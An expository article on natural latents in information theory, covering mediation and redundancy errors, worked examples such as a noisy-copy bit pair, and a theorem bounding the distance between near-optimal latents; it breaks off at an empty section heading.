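# Choosing among nearly equally good latent variables: underdetermination and canonical choice

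## Latent variables and the conditions they are asked to meet

A latent variable is a quantity that a statistical model adds to the observed quantities to explain how they are related. Psychologists who find that scores on very different tests rise and fall together may posit a general ability underlying the scores. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature instead of listing its molecules. Because the data do not contain the latent itself, two modellers can fit the same data with different latents. Research on natural abstraction, the idea that many kinds of minds will settle on roughly the same concepts in the same world, has produced a set of conditions for a good latent. A latent that meets them is called a natural latent. In most cases of interest, though, latents meet the conditions only approximately, and many different latents can then meet them about equally well.

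Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, set out the problem with two agents, Alice and Bob, who have learned to predict the same observations and assign the same probability to every possible outcome. Their models may still share no internal structure. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that, whatever hidden variable Bob uses, hers is a function of it, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

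They trace the difficulty to a problem of indeterminacy that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. In *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, Quine (1975) considered theories that agree on every observation but contradict each other. One of his examples swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physical theory. The new theory contradicts the old one, but Quine thought the difference was only one of wording, since swapping the words back removes it. He left open whether our theories must also have rivals that no reinterpretation of terms can reconcile with them. Johannesson (2022), who discusses the example at length in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, proves that such rivals exist for a large class of theories in first-order logic, namely consistent ones whose axioms a computer could list and which posit infinitely many unobservable entities.

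The distinction also applies to probabilistic models. If Alice's variable takes the values 0 and 1 where Bob's takes "low" and "high", a two-line dictionary translates between them. Problems arise when no dictionary can translate between two latents.

### Measuring information in bits

The conditions on latents use four measures from information theory. The entropy of a variable A, H(A) = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a), is the average uncertainty about its value. A flip of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a flip of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits.

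Conditional entropy, H(B|A), is the uncertainty about B that remains on average for someone who knows A. It is zero exactly when A determines B. If A is a fair bit and B is a copy of A that a noisy channel flips one time in ten, H(B|A) is 0.47 bits.

Mutual information, I(A;B) = H(B) − H(B|A), measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. For the noisy copy it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and for independent variables it is zero. The conditional form I(A;B|C) is the information that A and B still share, on average, for someone who already knows C. It can be larger than I(A;B). If A and B are separate fair coin flips and C records whether they match, then I(A;B) is zero but I(A;B|C) is 1 bit, because C and A together reveal B.

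The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q), is the average number of extra bits needed to encode samples from P using a code designed for Q. If a forecaster gives heads a probability of 3/4 when the coin is fair, the divergence is 0.21 bits per toss. Researchers on natural latents use KL divergence to measure how badly an independence assumption fails. They write down the distribution that would hold if the assumption were true, and compute the divergence of the actual distribution from it. The mutual information between A and B is one such divergence, where P is the joint distribution P[A, B] and Q is P[A]P[B].

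### Mediation and redundancy

The observables are the variables X1, ..., Xn, whose joint distribution P[X] the modeller starts from. A latent Λ is any further variable that the modeller adds by stating a conditional distribution P[Λ|X], which gives the probability of each value of Λ for each outcome of the observables. *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), an earlier blog post on the same framework, explains that defining Λ conditional on X is convenient because different agents observe the same frequencies P[X], so they are free to choose only P[Λ|X].

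The definition does not require the observables to cause the latent. For example, a coin's probability of heads might be either 1/4 or 3/4, with even odds. One would normally think of this bias as producing the flip, but as a latent over a single flip, it is the rule that assigns probability 3/4 to "bias 3/4" after heads and 1/4 after tails. The average energy of a gas is a simpler case because the state of the gas determines it, so every probability in P[Λ|X] is 0 or 1.

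A latent is a mediator if the observables are independent given its value:

P[X1, ..., Xn | Λ] = P[X1|Λ] × ... × P[Xn|Λ].

When someone rolls a die of unknown bias many times, the early rolls help predict the later ones only because they reveal something about the bias, so they don't help a person who already knows it. The mediation error of a latent Λ measures the dependence that remains between the observables X1, ..., Xn given Λ. It is the KL divergence of P[X,Λ] from P[Λ] P[X1|Λ] ... P[Xn|Λ]. With two observables, this is the conditional mutual information I(X1;X2|Λ).

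Mediators are easy to find. X1 mediates between X1 and X2, because once X1 is known, X2 gives no further information about it. X2 and the full list of observables are also mediators. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's latents are both mediators, because a model meant to explain the observations should account for the interactions among them. Bob could still use X1 or X2 as his latent. If Alice's latent must be a function of any mediator Bob might pick, it must be a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone.

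A latent satisfies the redundancy condition, and is called a redund, if each observable alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X1) = ... = fₙ(Xn) for some functions f₁, ..., fₙ. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a photograph of a bicycle, in which any small patch of the frame shows the bicycle's colour. The redundancy errors are the conditional entropies H(Λ|Xi). Like the mediation error, they are KL divergences. If Xi determines Λ, then Λ is independent of a copy of itself given Xi, and the divergence for that independence statement is H(Λ|Xi).

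As an example of an approximate redund, suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1000 times and then another 1000 times, with all biases equally likely beforehand. Let Λ be the median of her first batch, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. The first batch determines Λ, and the second nearly does, leaving an entropy that Wentworth and Lorell compute as 0.058 bits. Nearly all of this entropy comes from biases within about 0.03 of one half, where either heads or tails could be the majority. But the median is a poor mediator, because each batch gives a much more precise estimate of the bias than whether it is above or below one half. The two batches therefore still carry information about each other given the median.

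A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, exactly or to within a stated error. Wentworth and Lorell prove that these are the latents that give Alice her guarantee.

### Stochastic and deterministic versions

There are two versions of the redundancy condition in use. For two observables and an error ε they are as follows.

| Condition | Stochastic version | Deterministic version |
|---|---|---|
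| Mediation | I(X1;X2∣Λ) ≤ ε | I(X1;X2∣Λ) ≤ ε |
| Redundancy in X1 | I(Λ;X2∣X1) ≤ ε | H(Λ∣X1) ≤ ε |
| Redundancy in X2 | I(Λ;X1∣X2) ≤ ε | H(Λ∣X2) ≤ ε |

The deterministic error H(Λ|X1) measures all the uncertainty about Λ that remains once X1 is known. The stochastic error I(Λ;X2|X1) measures only the part of that uncertainty that learning X2 would remove. The difference between them is H(Λ|X1,X2), the randomness in Λ that remains when both observables are known. This is zero for a deterministic latent, which is a function of the observables, so its two errors are equal. It can be large for a stochastic latent. For example, adding an independent fair coin flip to any latent raises each deterministic error by one bit but leaves the stochastic errors unchanged.

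A latent's total error is its mediation error plus its redundancy errors, so the total depends on which version of redundancy one uses.

The deterministic version gives shorter proofs and better bounds, according to the blog post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024), but it is harder to apply to some standard examples. The bias of a die, for instance, is a real number with infinitely many digits, and no finite number of rolls can determine them all. The post therefore uses the bias "to reasonable precision", which 1000 rolls can approximately determine. This example does not settle how much is lost in general by requiring a deterministic latent.

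### One observable or all but one

With more than two observables, redundancy can be strong or weak. Under strong redundancy, any single observable gives approximately the same information about the latent as all of them together. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024) illustrates this with a bucket of water at equilibrium, where a thermometer in any one part gives the temperature of the whole. Under weak redundancy, leaving out any one observable loses almost no information about the latent. For example, 999 rolls of a die give about the same estimate of its bias as 1000 rolls, although a single roll gives very little information. With two observables, the two conditions are the same. The definition of a redund above uses strong redundancy.

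The gap between the strong and weak redundancy errors can be large. The same post gives an example in which a hidden quantity θ follows a standard normal distribution and 24 instruments measure it, each with independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.5. The readings are independent given θ, so θ is an exact mediator. A single reading reduces the variance of θ from 1 to 1/5, and all 24 reduce it to 1/97. The strong redundancy error (in its stochastic version) is therefore ½ log₂(97/5), or 2.139 bits. The weak error, which compares 23 readings with 24, is ½ log₂(97/93), or 0.030 bits.

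A common remedy is to group the observables into larger ones. If the first 12 readings become X1 and the other 12 become X2, the strong error falls to 0.49 bits. Adding more instruments would not reduce it further, because doubling the data roughly halves the variance, which contributes half a bit of error however large the batches are. But the information that the two halves share, already 2.31 bits here, would grow, so the error would become small relative to the information to be explained. Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same grouping for 1000 rolls of a die, because the error bounds they prove get worse as the number of observables rises.

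Small details of a latent can decide whether it passes even the weak test. *Natural Latents: The Math* compares two latents for a long series of die rolls. The first, a bias drawn at random from the values that the rolls make plausible, is approximately natural. The second, the exact frequency of each face, is not, because anyone who knows the frequencies and all the rolls but one can deduce the missing roll. Both redundancy and mediation therefore fail. The random draw avoids this problem because it blurs the last digits of the frequencies, which contain the information about individual rolls.

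### The exact case

When a natural latent exists with no error, it is visible in the table of joint probabilities. In the example below, X1 and X2 each take four values, and the probabilities are in sixteenths.

| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 | X2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| X1 = 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The table splits into two blocks, one at the upper left and one at the lower right. Let Λ be the label of the block. Either observable determines Λ, so Λ is a redund. Inside the upper block, X1 = 1 is three times as likely as X1 = 2 in both columns, so the column gives no further information about the row. In the lower block the two rows are identical, so the row gives no further information about the column. Λ is therefore also a mediator, which makes it a natural latent. The mutual information between X1 and X2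 and the entropy of Λ are both exactly 1 bit.

Every exact natural latent over two observables has this form. As Wentworth and Lorell point out, redundancy means that f₁(X1) = f₂(X2) with probability 1, which is a deterministic constraint between the observables. Every cell of the table that violates this constraint has probability zero, and the remaining cells form the blocks. Mediation then requires X1 and X2 to be independent within each block. The blocks may not be visible in the table, because reordering its rows and columns can scatter their cells without changing the distribution.

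Other latents over the same table fail in different ways. The errors below are in bits, with redundancy in its deterministic version.

| Latent | Mediation error | H(Λ∣X1) | H(Λ∣X2) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The block label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 itself | 0 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| The pair (X1, X2) | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.81 |
| The block label and an unrelated fair coin flip | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

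A constant contains too little information, while the pair contains too much. The label with the coin flip has the highest total error here, but it would have none under the stochastic version.

### Why approximation is the normal situation

Exact natural latents depend on the zeros in the table, and a little noise removes those zeros. Suppose that one time in a hundred the recording equipment fails and reports one of the sixteen cells at random. Any row can then occur with any column, so a function of X1 that always agrees with a function of X2 must be constant. The constant is therefore the only exact redund, and because it leaves 0.96 bits of dependence between the observables, no exact natural latent exists. The block that X1 falls in is still an excellent summary. Its mediation error is about 0.0005 bits, X1 determines it, and H(Λ|X2) is 0.045 bits.

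*Natural Latents: The Math* notes that a distribution with no zeros has an exact natural latent only if the observables are independent, in which case a constant is a natural latent. Noise that can turn any outcome into any other removes all zeros from a distribution, and most real measurements have noise of roughly that kind. Wentworth and Lorell therefore say that the interesting cases are usually approximate.

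The leading example is an ideal gas at equilibrium in a closed container. The observables are the detailed molecular states of chunks of the gas that lie some distance apart, and the latent is the temperature. Any one chunk is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, which gives redundancy. Chaotic motion removes almost all other dependence between distant chunks, so their molecular states are close to independent given the temperature, which gives mediation. Both conditions hold only approximately, because two chunks yield slightly different estimates and a faint dependence between them remains. When the pressure is also uncertain, the latent is the pair of pressure and temperature.

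Some systems have no meaningful natural latent, even approximately. *Natural Latents: The Math* gives the example of two flips of a coin of unknown bias, which are too few to determine the bias. If all biases are equally likely, the flips match two-thirds of the time and share only 0.08 bits of information. The bias is an exact mediator, but each of its stochastic redundancy errors is 0.20 bits, more than twice what the flips share. A constant has a total error of only 0.08 bits, even though it explains none of the information the flips share. A low total error is therefore impressive only when the observables share much more information than the size of the error.

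*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* observes that when good approximate natural latents exist, there will typically be more than one. A latent with less mediation error than another may have more redundancy error.

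## How two candidate latents can differ

Two latents that both come close to meeting the conditions may differ only in notation, or one may contain a million bits that the other lacks. The conditional entropies H(Λ|Λ′) and H(Λ′|Λ) help distinguish these cases. When both are zero, each latent determines the other, so the two are isomorphic. When only H(Λ|Λ′) is zero, Λ′ contains all the information in Λ and more. When neither is zero, each contains information that the other lacks. How much the difference matters depends on what the extra information is about.

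### Renamed values and added noise

Renaming the values of a latent changes none of its errors, because entropies and KL divergences depend only on probabilities. For example, a temperature in Celsius is isomorphic to the same temperature in Fahrenheit. In the deterministic version, two exact natural latents can differ only in this way, since both must be the block label, possibly with its values renamed. In the approximate case, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* proves that a natural latent is unique up to approximate isomorphism, meaning that knowing either of two such latents leaves little uncertainty about the other. This uniqueness makes a natural latent an obvious choice for two parties who want to communicate.

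Renaming is therefore harmless in principle, but conditional entropy doesn't measure how hard the translation is to find or use. A temperature reading encrypted with a fixed key is isomorphic to the original but useless to someone without the key. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that although their theorem guarantees that a translation exists, the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

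Adding independent noise to a latent also doesn't affect how well it predicts the observables. Suppose Bob's latent consists of Alice's latent and a private coin flip. The flip gives him no information about the data, and he can recover Alice's latent by ignoring it. Alice can't determine the result of Bob's flip, but she can add her own coin flip to get a latent with exactly the same statistical relationship to the observables as Bob's.

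Bob's latent sometimes contains noise that he can't remove by deleting a part of it. If Alice's latent is a fair bit, Bob's could consist of a coin flip and a second bit that records whether the coin matches Alice's bit. Each of Bob's bits alone is unrelated to the observables. Together they determine Alice's latent, so deleting either one would destroy all the useful information.

### Rare events

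Some latents agree almost always and differ only in unusual circumstances. Suppose the observables are the weather records of two neighbouring farms, and Alice's latent is whether the day was wet or dry. Bob's latent is the same, except that it has a third value, hail, for one in 500 wet days. If half of all days are wet, H(Bob's latent|Alice's latent) is about 0.01 bits, and adding the third value cannot change the mediation error or either redundancy error by more than that. The error conditions therefore give almost no reason to prefer either latent. Entropy weights events by probability, not by importance, so this is true even though the difference might matter a great deal to a farmer with a crop to insure.

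*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines "approximately determined" as low conditional entropy and warns that this may not match other meanings of the phrase, such as being able to guess the value with high probability. Low conditional entropy does make a latent easy to guess. If H(Λ|X) is at most ε bits, the best guess at Λ from X is wrong at most a fraction ε/2 of the time. But a latent that is easy to guess can still have high conditional entropy, because a rare event can contain a lot of information. If a latent is predictable from X 99.9% of the time and otherwise takes one of 2^10,000 equally likely values, its conditional entropy is about 10 bits.

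*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives an extreme example with a noisy channel that carries a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the output is a perfect copy of the input, while the other is almost certain that it is random and unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2^−50, so about 50 bits of evidence would move either agent to the other's beliefs, and the KL divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits in each direction.

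For the first agent, the input is almost an exact natural latent. It mediates perfectly, and the output determines it unless the channel is broken, a rare possibility that adds about a billionth of a bit of redundancy error. For the second agent, a constant is almost an exact natural latent, with a mediation error of about the same size. The first agent's latent therefore contains a million more bits of information about the data than the second agent's, which contains none.

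However, each latent suits only its own agent's distribution. A constant would leave about a million bits of dependence unexplained under the first agent's beliefs, and the input would have a redundancy error of about a million bits under the second agent's. Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, and the example shows that a KL divergence of 50 bits between them is enough to make their latents very different.

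*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* discusses several remedies, including a different measure of closeness and a theory built around a single true distribution. It also considers making each agent's latent by resampling, which means replacing every observable with a fresh draw from its distribution given the others. The two resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but the predictions based on their values differ by only about 100 bits on average.

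Some readers of the post doubted that the sensitivity is a fault. One commenter pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists model the brain, however complicated the brain is. The same commenter suggested that a person with two incompatible hypotheses would keep a separate set of concepts for each and try to find out which is true, instead of deriving one latent from the mixture.

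### Finer and coarser resolution

Two latents can differ in resolution. A temperature in tenths of a degree determines the temperature rounded down to whole degrees, but not vice versa. If all ten tenths are equally likely, the finer latent contains log₂ 10, or about 3.3, extra bits. Unlike the result of an unrelated coin flip, these bits are about the observables, so switching to the coarser latent may reduce predictive power. But with the finer latent, each observable must determine the temperature more precisely. When the latent is a coin's bias, for instance, finer resolution reduces the mediation error but increases the redundancy errors.

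Two latents of the same resolution can also differ in where they put the boundaries between values. Suppose Alice rounds every temperature down to a whole degree, while Bob rounds to the nearest degree. When Alice's value is 20, Bob's is equally likely to be 20 or 21, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. If both switched to thousandths of a degree, their values would never be more than a thousandth of a degree apart, but the uncertainty would still be 1 bit, because conditional entropy doesn't depend on the distances between values. This kind of mismatch is harmless for most practical purposes.

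### A different division into observables

The conditions apply to a list of observables, so the natural latent can depend on how a modeller divides the data into that list. Suppose two newspapers each print the winner of the same evenly matched final and the result of the same fair coin toss. If each newspaper is one observable, the exact natural latent is the pair of results, which has an entropy of 2 bits. If the two match reports form one observable and the two toss reports form the other, the observables are independent, and the exact natural latent is a constant, which has an entropy of 0 bits. Both latents have zero error under their own division.

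Wentworth and Lorell therefore assume that Alice and Bob can agree on how to break up the data into observables. They usually picture the observables as separated in space or time, although their theorems do not require this. The agents need not agree about everything they observe, because the guarantee applies only to the observables they share.

One of their examples shows how the time between two states can affect the latent. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the present one. Over a suitable number of steps, part of the state may almost certainly stay the same while the rest stops depending on where it started. The part that stays the same is then an approximate natural latent between the first state and the last. The latent can be different over a longer interval. For example, the temperature of a cup of coffee is a good latent for two moments a few seconds apart, but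 a poor one for two moments a day apart.

How the data is divided into observables also affects the score of a fixed latent. Wentworth and Lorell, for example, group 1000 die rolls into two batches of 500. The numbers are easier to work out for 1000 flips of a coin with a uniform prior over its bias. A single flip gives 0.28 bits of information about the bias, 500 flips give 3.9 bits and 1000 flips give 4.4 bits. The bias therefore has 1000 stochastic redundancy errors of 4.1 bits each if every flip is a separate observable, but only two errors of 0.5 bits each if the flips are grouped into two batches. The bias is an exact mediator in both cases, so only the redundancy errors change.

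A total error therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing which observables it refers to. Two modellers may report different totals for the same latent only because they divided the data into observables differently.

### The noisy-copy pair

Two latents over the same observables can differ in content, and these differences are the hardest to dismiss. Two bits are enough to produce them. Let X be a fair bit, and let Y be X flipped with probability q. When q is 0.11, the joint probabilities are as follows.

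| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.445 | 0.055 |
| X = 1 | 0.055 | 0.445 |

At this noise level H(X|Y) is 0.4999 bits and I(X;Y) is 0.5001 bits, so Y removes almost exactly half of the uncertainty about X. The next table gives the errors, in bits, of five deterministic latents. Readers can calculate these unpublished figures from the four joint probabilities.

| Latent | Mediation error | H(Λ∣X) | H(Λ∣Y) | Deterministic total error |
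|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Y | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| "Both are 0" | 0.009 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.509 |
| "Both are 1" | 0.009 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.509 |

A constant latent explains none of the dependence between X and Y, so all of that dependence counts as mediation error. Using X itself as the latent explains all of the dependence, but Y only partly determines X.

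The latent "both are 0" is a yes-or-no variable. If X is 1, the answer is no. If X is 0, the answer depends on Y, which leaves 0.4999 bits of uncertainty. X is 0 half the time, so the redundancy error is 0.250 bits. The same reasoning applies to Y.

The mediation error of "both are 0" is small because the two observables are nearly independent given either answer. When the answer is yes, both are fixed, so neither can depend on the other. When the answer is no, both are 1 about 80% of the time, and each of the two possible mismatches occurs about 10% of the time. Two independent bits that were each 0 with probability 10% would both be 0 with probability 1%, so ruling out that case creates very little dependence.

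These five latents have quite different content, but their total errors lie within 0.01 bits of each other, so ranking them by total error gives very little guidance about content. The constant contains no information, while X contains a full bit, and knowing X leaves half a bit of uncertainty about Y. The smallest total is about as large as the information that X and Y share, so a latent that explains all the dependence between X and Y but has a large redundancy error can score the same as one that explains none of it and has no redundancy error.

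The ranking becomes more useful with less noise. At q = 0.01, X, Y, "both are 0" and "both are 1" all have totals of about 0.081 bits, while the constant has a total of 0.919. The first four are now almost the same latent apart from the names of their values, because they can disagree only when X and Y differ, which happens one time in a hundred. Their remaining differences are of the rare-event kind.

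### The near-optimal set

The near-optimal set contains every latent whose total error is within a stated margin of the lowest attainable. These are the latents a modeller must still choose among after scoring every candidate and deciding that differences smaller than the margin do not matter.

For the noisy-copy pair, we can work out every deterministic member of the set. A deterministic latent sorts the four joint outcomes into groups, and there are fifteen ways to do this if the groups' names don't matter. The outcomes form a ring, from (0,0) to (0,1), (1,1), (1,0) and back to (0,0), in which neighbours share a value of X or Y. Each time a latent puts two neighbours in different groups, knowing only their shared value leaves the group uncertain, which adds 0.25 bits to the redundancy errors.

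Any latent other than the constant must cut the ring in at least two places, so its redundancy errors sum to at least 0.4999 bits. X and Y have exactly that much redundancy error and no mediation error, while the constant has a total error of 0.5001 bits. No deterministic latent therefore has a lower total error than X or Y. The latents "both are 0" and "both are 1" also make two cuts, but they have a little mediation error. The best of the remaining ten latents make three cuts and have a total error of 0.750 bits.

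A margin of 0.001 bits admits X, Y and the constant, and a margin of 0.01 bits admits all five latents in the table. Widening the margin further adds no deterministic latent until it reaches almost a quarter of a bit. The set of admitted latents is small only because they must be functions of the observables. If stochastic latents are allowed and the score is determined by the stochastic errors, the set is infinite, because adding independent noise to any member produces another member.

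### Ties from symmetry and ties from coincidence

X and Y tie because of a symmetry. Exchanging the two observables leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so any score that treats the two redundancy errors alike must give X and Y the same total, whatever the value of q. The latents "both are 0" and "both are 1" tie for a similar reason, since swapping 0 and 1 in both observables also leaves the joint distribution unchanged and turns one latent into the other. More data from the same source cannot break either tie. To prefer X to Y, a modeller needs a reason from outside the joint distribution, such as knowing that X was the message and Y the garbled copy, or a rule about symmetry.

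If the distribution were less symmetrical, X and Y would no longer tie. For example, if X were 1 only 40% of the time, with the same chance of a flip, X's total error would be 0.488 bits, while Y's would stay at 0.500.

Exchanging the observables or renaming their values cannot turn a constant into a latent that varies, so the tie between X and the constant has a different explanation. As the noise increases, the total error of X, H(X|Y), rises and the total error of the constant, I(X;Y), falls. The two totals happen to be equal at a noise level q of about 0.11003. At q = 0.10 they are 0.469 for X and 0.531 for the constant, and at q = 0.12 they are 0.529 and 0.471. The tie also depends on weighting all the errors equally. If mediation error counted twice, the constant would have a total of 1.000 bits and X would stay at 0.500.

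X and "both are 0" each cut the ring twice, so their redundancy errors have the same sum at every q. Only a small mediation error separates them, and it shrinks as the noise falls. The near-tie is therefore not specific to one noise level, and it does not come from a symmetry.

A modeller who estimates q from data may not be able to tell which side of the crossing point it is on. With 1000 observations of the pair, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.01, so the constant could easily come out better in one sample and X in the next. If q is exactly 0.11, it would take more than 100 million observations to reduce the standard error to the distance between q and the crossing point.

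## How far apart two near-optimal latents can be

In the noisy-copy pair at q = 0.11, a constant and X have almost the same total error, although X contains one bit of information and the constant contains none. Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem that limits how far two latents can disagree in this way. If a mediator and a redund over the same observables both have small errors, the mediator nearly determines the redund.

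### A mediator determines any redund

Let Λ and Λ′ be any two latents over the observables X1 and X2. Then

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1) + H(Λ′|X2).

The left side is the uncertainty about Λ′ remaining given Λ. The right side contains the mediation error of Λ and the two redundancy errors of Λ′, in their deterministic version. If Λ is an exact mediator and Λ′ an exact redund, the right side is zero, so Λ determines Λ′.

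As an example of the exact case, suppose two newspapers have nothing in common except what both took from the same agency report. Any fact that a reader could learn from either newspaper alone must be in the report. The report is the mediator, and the fact is the redund.

The proof takes a few lines. Start by splitting the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that learning X1 would remove and the part that it would not:

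H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X1).

The last term is at most H(Λ′|X1), because knowing Λ in addition to X1 cannot increase the average uncertainty. As for the other term, the pair (Λ′, X2) gives at least as much information about X1 as Λ′ does alone. Counting the pair's information one variable at a time, with X2 first, gives

I(Λ′;X1|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′,X2;X1|Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2).

Here I(X1;X2|Λ) is the mediation error. The final term measures how much X1 reduces the uncertainty about Λ′, so it cannot exceed the uncertainty that was there to begin with:

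I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2) ≤ H(Λ′|Λ,X2) ≤ H(Λ′|X2).

Adding the pieces gives the theorem.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the same result with diagrams in which arrows show which variables depend on which. The error of a diagram is the KL divergence of the actual distribution from the one the diagram describes. They begin with X1 ← Λ → X2, whose error is the mediation error. By their Dangly Bit Lemma, attaching a copy of Λ′ to X1 adds at most H(Λ′|X1) to the error, and attaching another copy to X2 adds at most H(Λ′|X2). This produces the chain Λ′ ← X1 ← Λ → X2 → Λ′. Dropping X1 and X2 leaves Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′, and the error cannot rise, because discarding variables never increases a KL divergence. The error of this diagram is H(Λ′|Λ).

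With more than two observables, the inequality holds for every pair of them, so a modeller can use whichever pair gives the lowest bound.

### The distance between two natural latents

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so two natural latents Λ and Λ′ can each play either role. The theorem then limits both H(Λ′|Λ) and H(Λ|Λ′), which makes the two latents approximately isomorphic. (It also follows that an exact natural latent is a function of every mediator and determines every redund.)

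The sum H(Λ|Λ′) + H(Λ′|Λ) is called the variation of information. It behaves like an ordinary distance. It is the same in both directions, it is zero exactly when the latents are isomorphic, and going from one latent to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. Adding the two inequalities gives

H(Λ|Λ′) + H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ (total error of Λ) + (total error of Λ′),

where both totals use the deterministic redundancy errors. Each latent contributes its mediation error to one inequality and its redundancy errors to the other.

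So if every latent in a set has a total error of at most t bits, no two of them are more than 2t bits apart. If a modeller instead limits each of the three errors to ε bits, the greatest possible distance is 6ε bits.

When an exact natural latent exists, its total error is zero, so any other latent's distance from it is at most that other latent's total error. In the four-by-four table that splits into two blocks, the block label is an exact natural latent. The constant is 1 bit away from it, X1 is 0.91 bits away and the pair (X1, X2) is 1.81 bits away. Each distance equals that latent's total error, so the bound is tight in all three cases. The bound is loose for the latent that combines the block label with an unrelated coin flip, which has a total error of 2 bits but is only 1 bit from the label.

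The bound on the distance between two latents in a near-optimal set depends on the lowest attainable error plus the margin. A modeller can shrink the margin by measuring errors more carefully, but the bound will never fall below twice the lowest attainable error. If even the best latent has a large error, the theorem does not rule out large differences among the near-optimal latents.

### Latents with randomness of their own

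The slack in the coin-flip example arises because the deterministic errors count irrelevant noise twice, once for each observable. A version of the theorem for stochastic latents avoids this. If the randomness in Λ is separate from the randomness in Λ′, so that the two latents are independent given the observables, the same steps lead to

I(Λ′;X1,X2|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X2|X1) + I(Λ′;X1|X2).

The left side is now the information about the observables that Λ′ adds to Λ. Private noise in either latent does not affect it. The conclusion is weaker than before. Alice may be unable to work out the value of Bob's latent, but she knows it would tell her little more about the data.

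The requirement that the randomness be separate matters. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent fair bits, Alice's latent is her own coin flip, and Bob's latent records whether Alice's coin matches X1. Each latent alone is independent of the observables, so every stochastic error is zero. But someone who knows both can work out X1, so Bob's latent adds a full bit to Alice's.

### Latents as far apart as the theorem allows

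The noisy-copy pair shows that the bound cannot be improved in general. Let Λ be a constant and let Λ′ be X. The constant gives no information about X, so the left side of the theorem is H(X), which is 1 bit. On the right, the constant's mediation error is I(X;Y), and the redundancy errors of X are 0 and H(X|Y). These add up to H(X), so the two sides are equal at every noise level.

At q = 0.11, the five deterministic latents with a total error of about half a bit are the following distances apart, in bits.

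| | Constant | X | Y | "Both are 0" | "Both are 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| X | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.509 | 0.509 |
| Y | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.509 | 0.509 |
| "Both are 0" | 0.991 | 0.509 | 0.509 | 0 | 0.797 |
| "Both are 1" | 0.991 | 0.509 | 0.509 | 0.797 | 0 |

The largest total error among the five is 0.509 bits, so the theorem allows distances of up to 1.017 bits. The actual maximum is 1 bit, equal to the entropy of X, so the theorem rules out almost nothing for these latents. Alice and Bob could each choose a latent within 0.01 bits of the best available, and their latents would still share no information if one of them chose the constant.

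The theorem becomes useful when there is less noise. At q = 0.01, the four latents other than the constant have total errors of about 0.081 bits, so no two of them can be more than about 0.162 bits apart. The distance between X and Y is exactly this maximum. The constant is still one bit from X, but its total error is now far too high for anyone to choose it.

Noise also limits how small the errors can be. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, a blog post from July 2026, considers two observables with a joint Gaussian distribution. As their correlation approaches 1, the largest of a latent's three stochastic errors cannot fall below about a fifth of a bit. But the information the observables share grows without limit, so a disagreement of that size matters less and less.

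### The median of a thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with Carol's two batches of 1000 coin flips. The mediator Λ is the coin's bias, and its mediation error is zero. The redund Λ′ is the median of the first batch. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median.

Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem with 0.058 bits as the limit on both redundancy errors, so the bias must determine the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the redundancy errors is zero, and treating the two errors separately halves the bound to 0.058 bits. They leave this improvement as an exercise.

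The actual uncertainty about the median, given the bias, is about 0.041 bits by direct calculation. This is lower than 0.058 bits because the second batch provides only an estimate of the bias, and the error in that estimate makes the median harder to predict.

The theorem gives Carol no comparable guarantee in the other direction, because the median is a poor mediator. The two batches still share about 2.9 bits of information once she knows the median.

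### What a small average leaves open

A conditional entropy is an average, so even when it is small, two latents can disagree about rare cases, such as the hail that Bob puts in its own category. If H(Λ′|Λ) is at most 0.058 bits, then Λ leaves half a bit or more of uncertainty about Λ′ on at most 11.6% of occasions. With a limit of 0.1 bits, Bob's latent could still have a category for something that happens about five days a year and that Alice's latent gives no information about.

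Making the limit smaller only makes the permitted exceptions rarer, which doesn't help Alice much if she mainly wants to understand Bob in emergencies. She can do better by applying the theorem to the data from emergency days alone, since it holds for any joint distribution. The errors must then be small on those days too, and they may not be, even for a latent that performs well on average.

### When the agents' predictions differ

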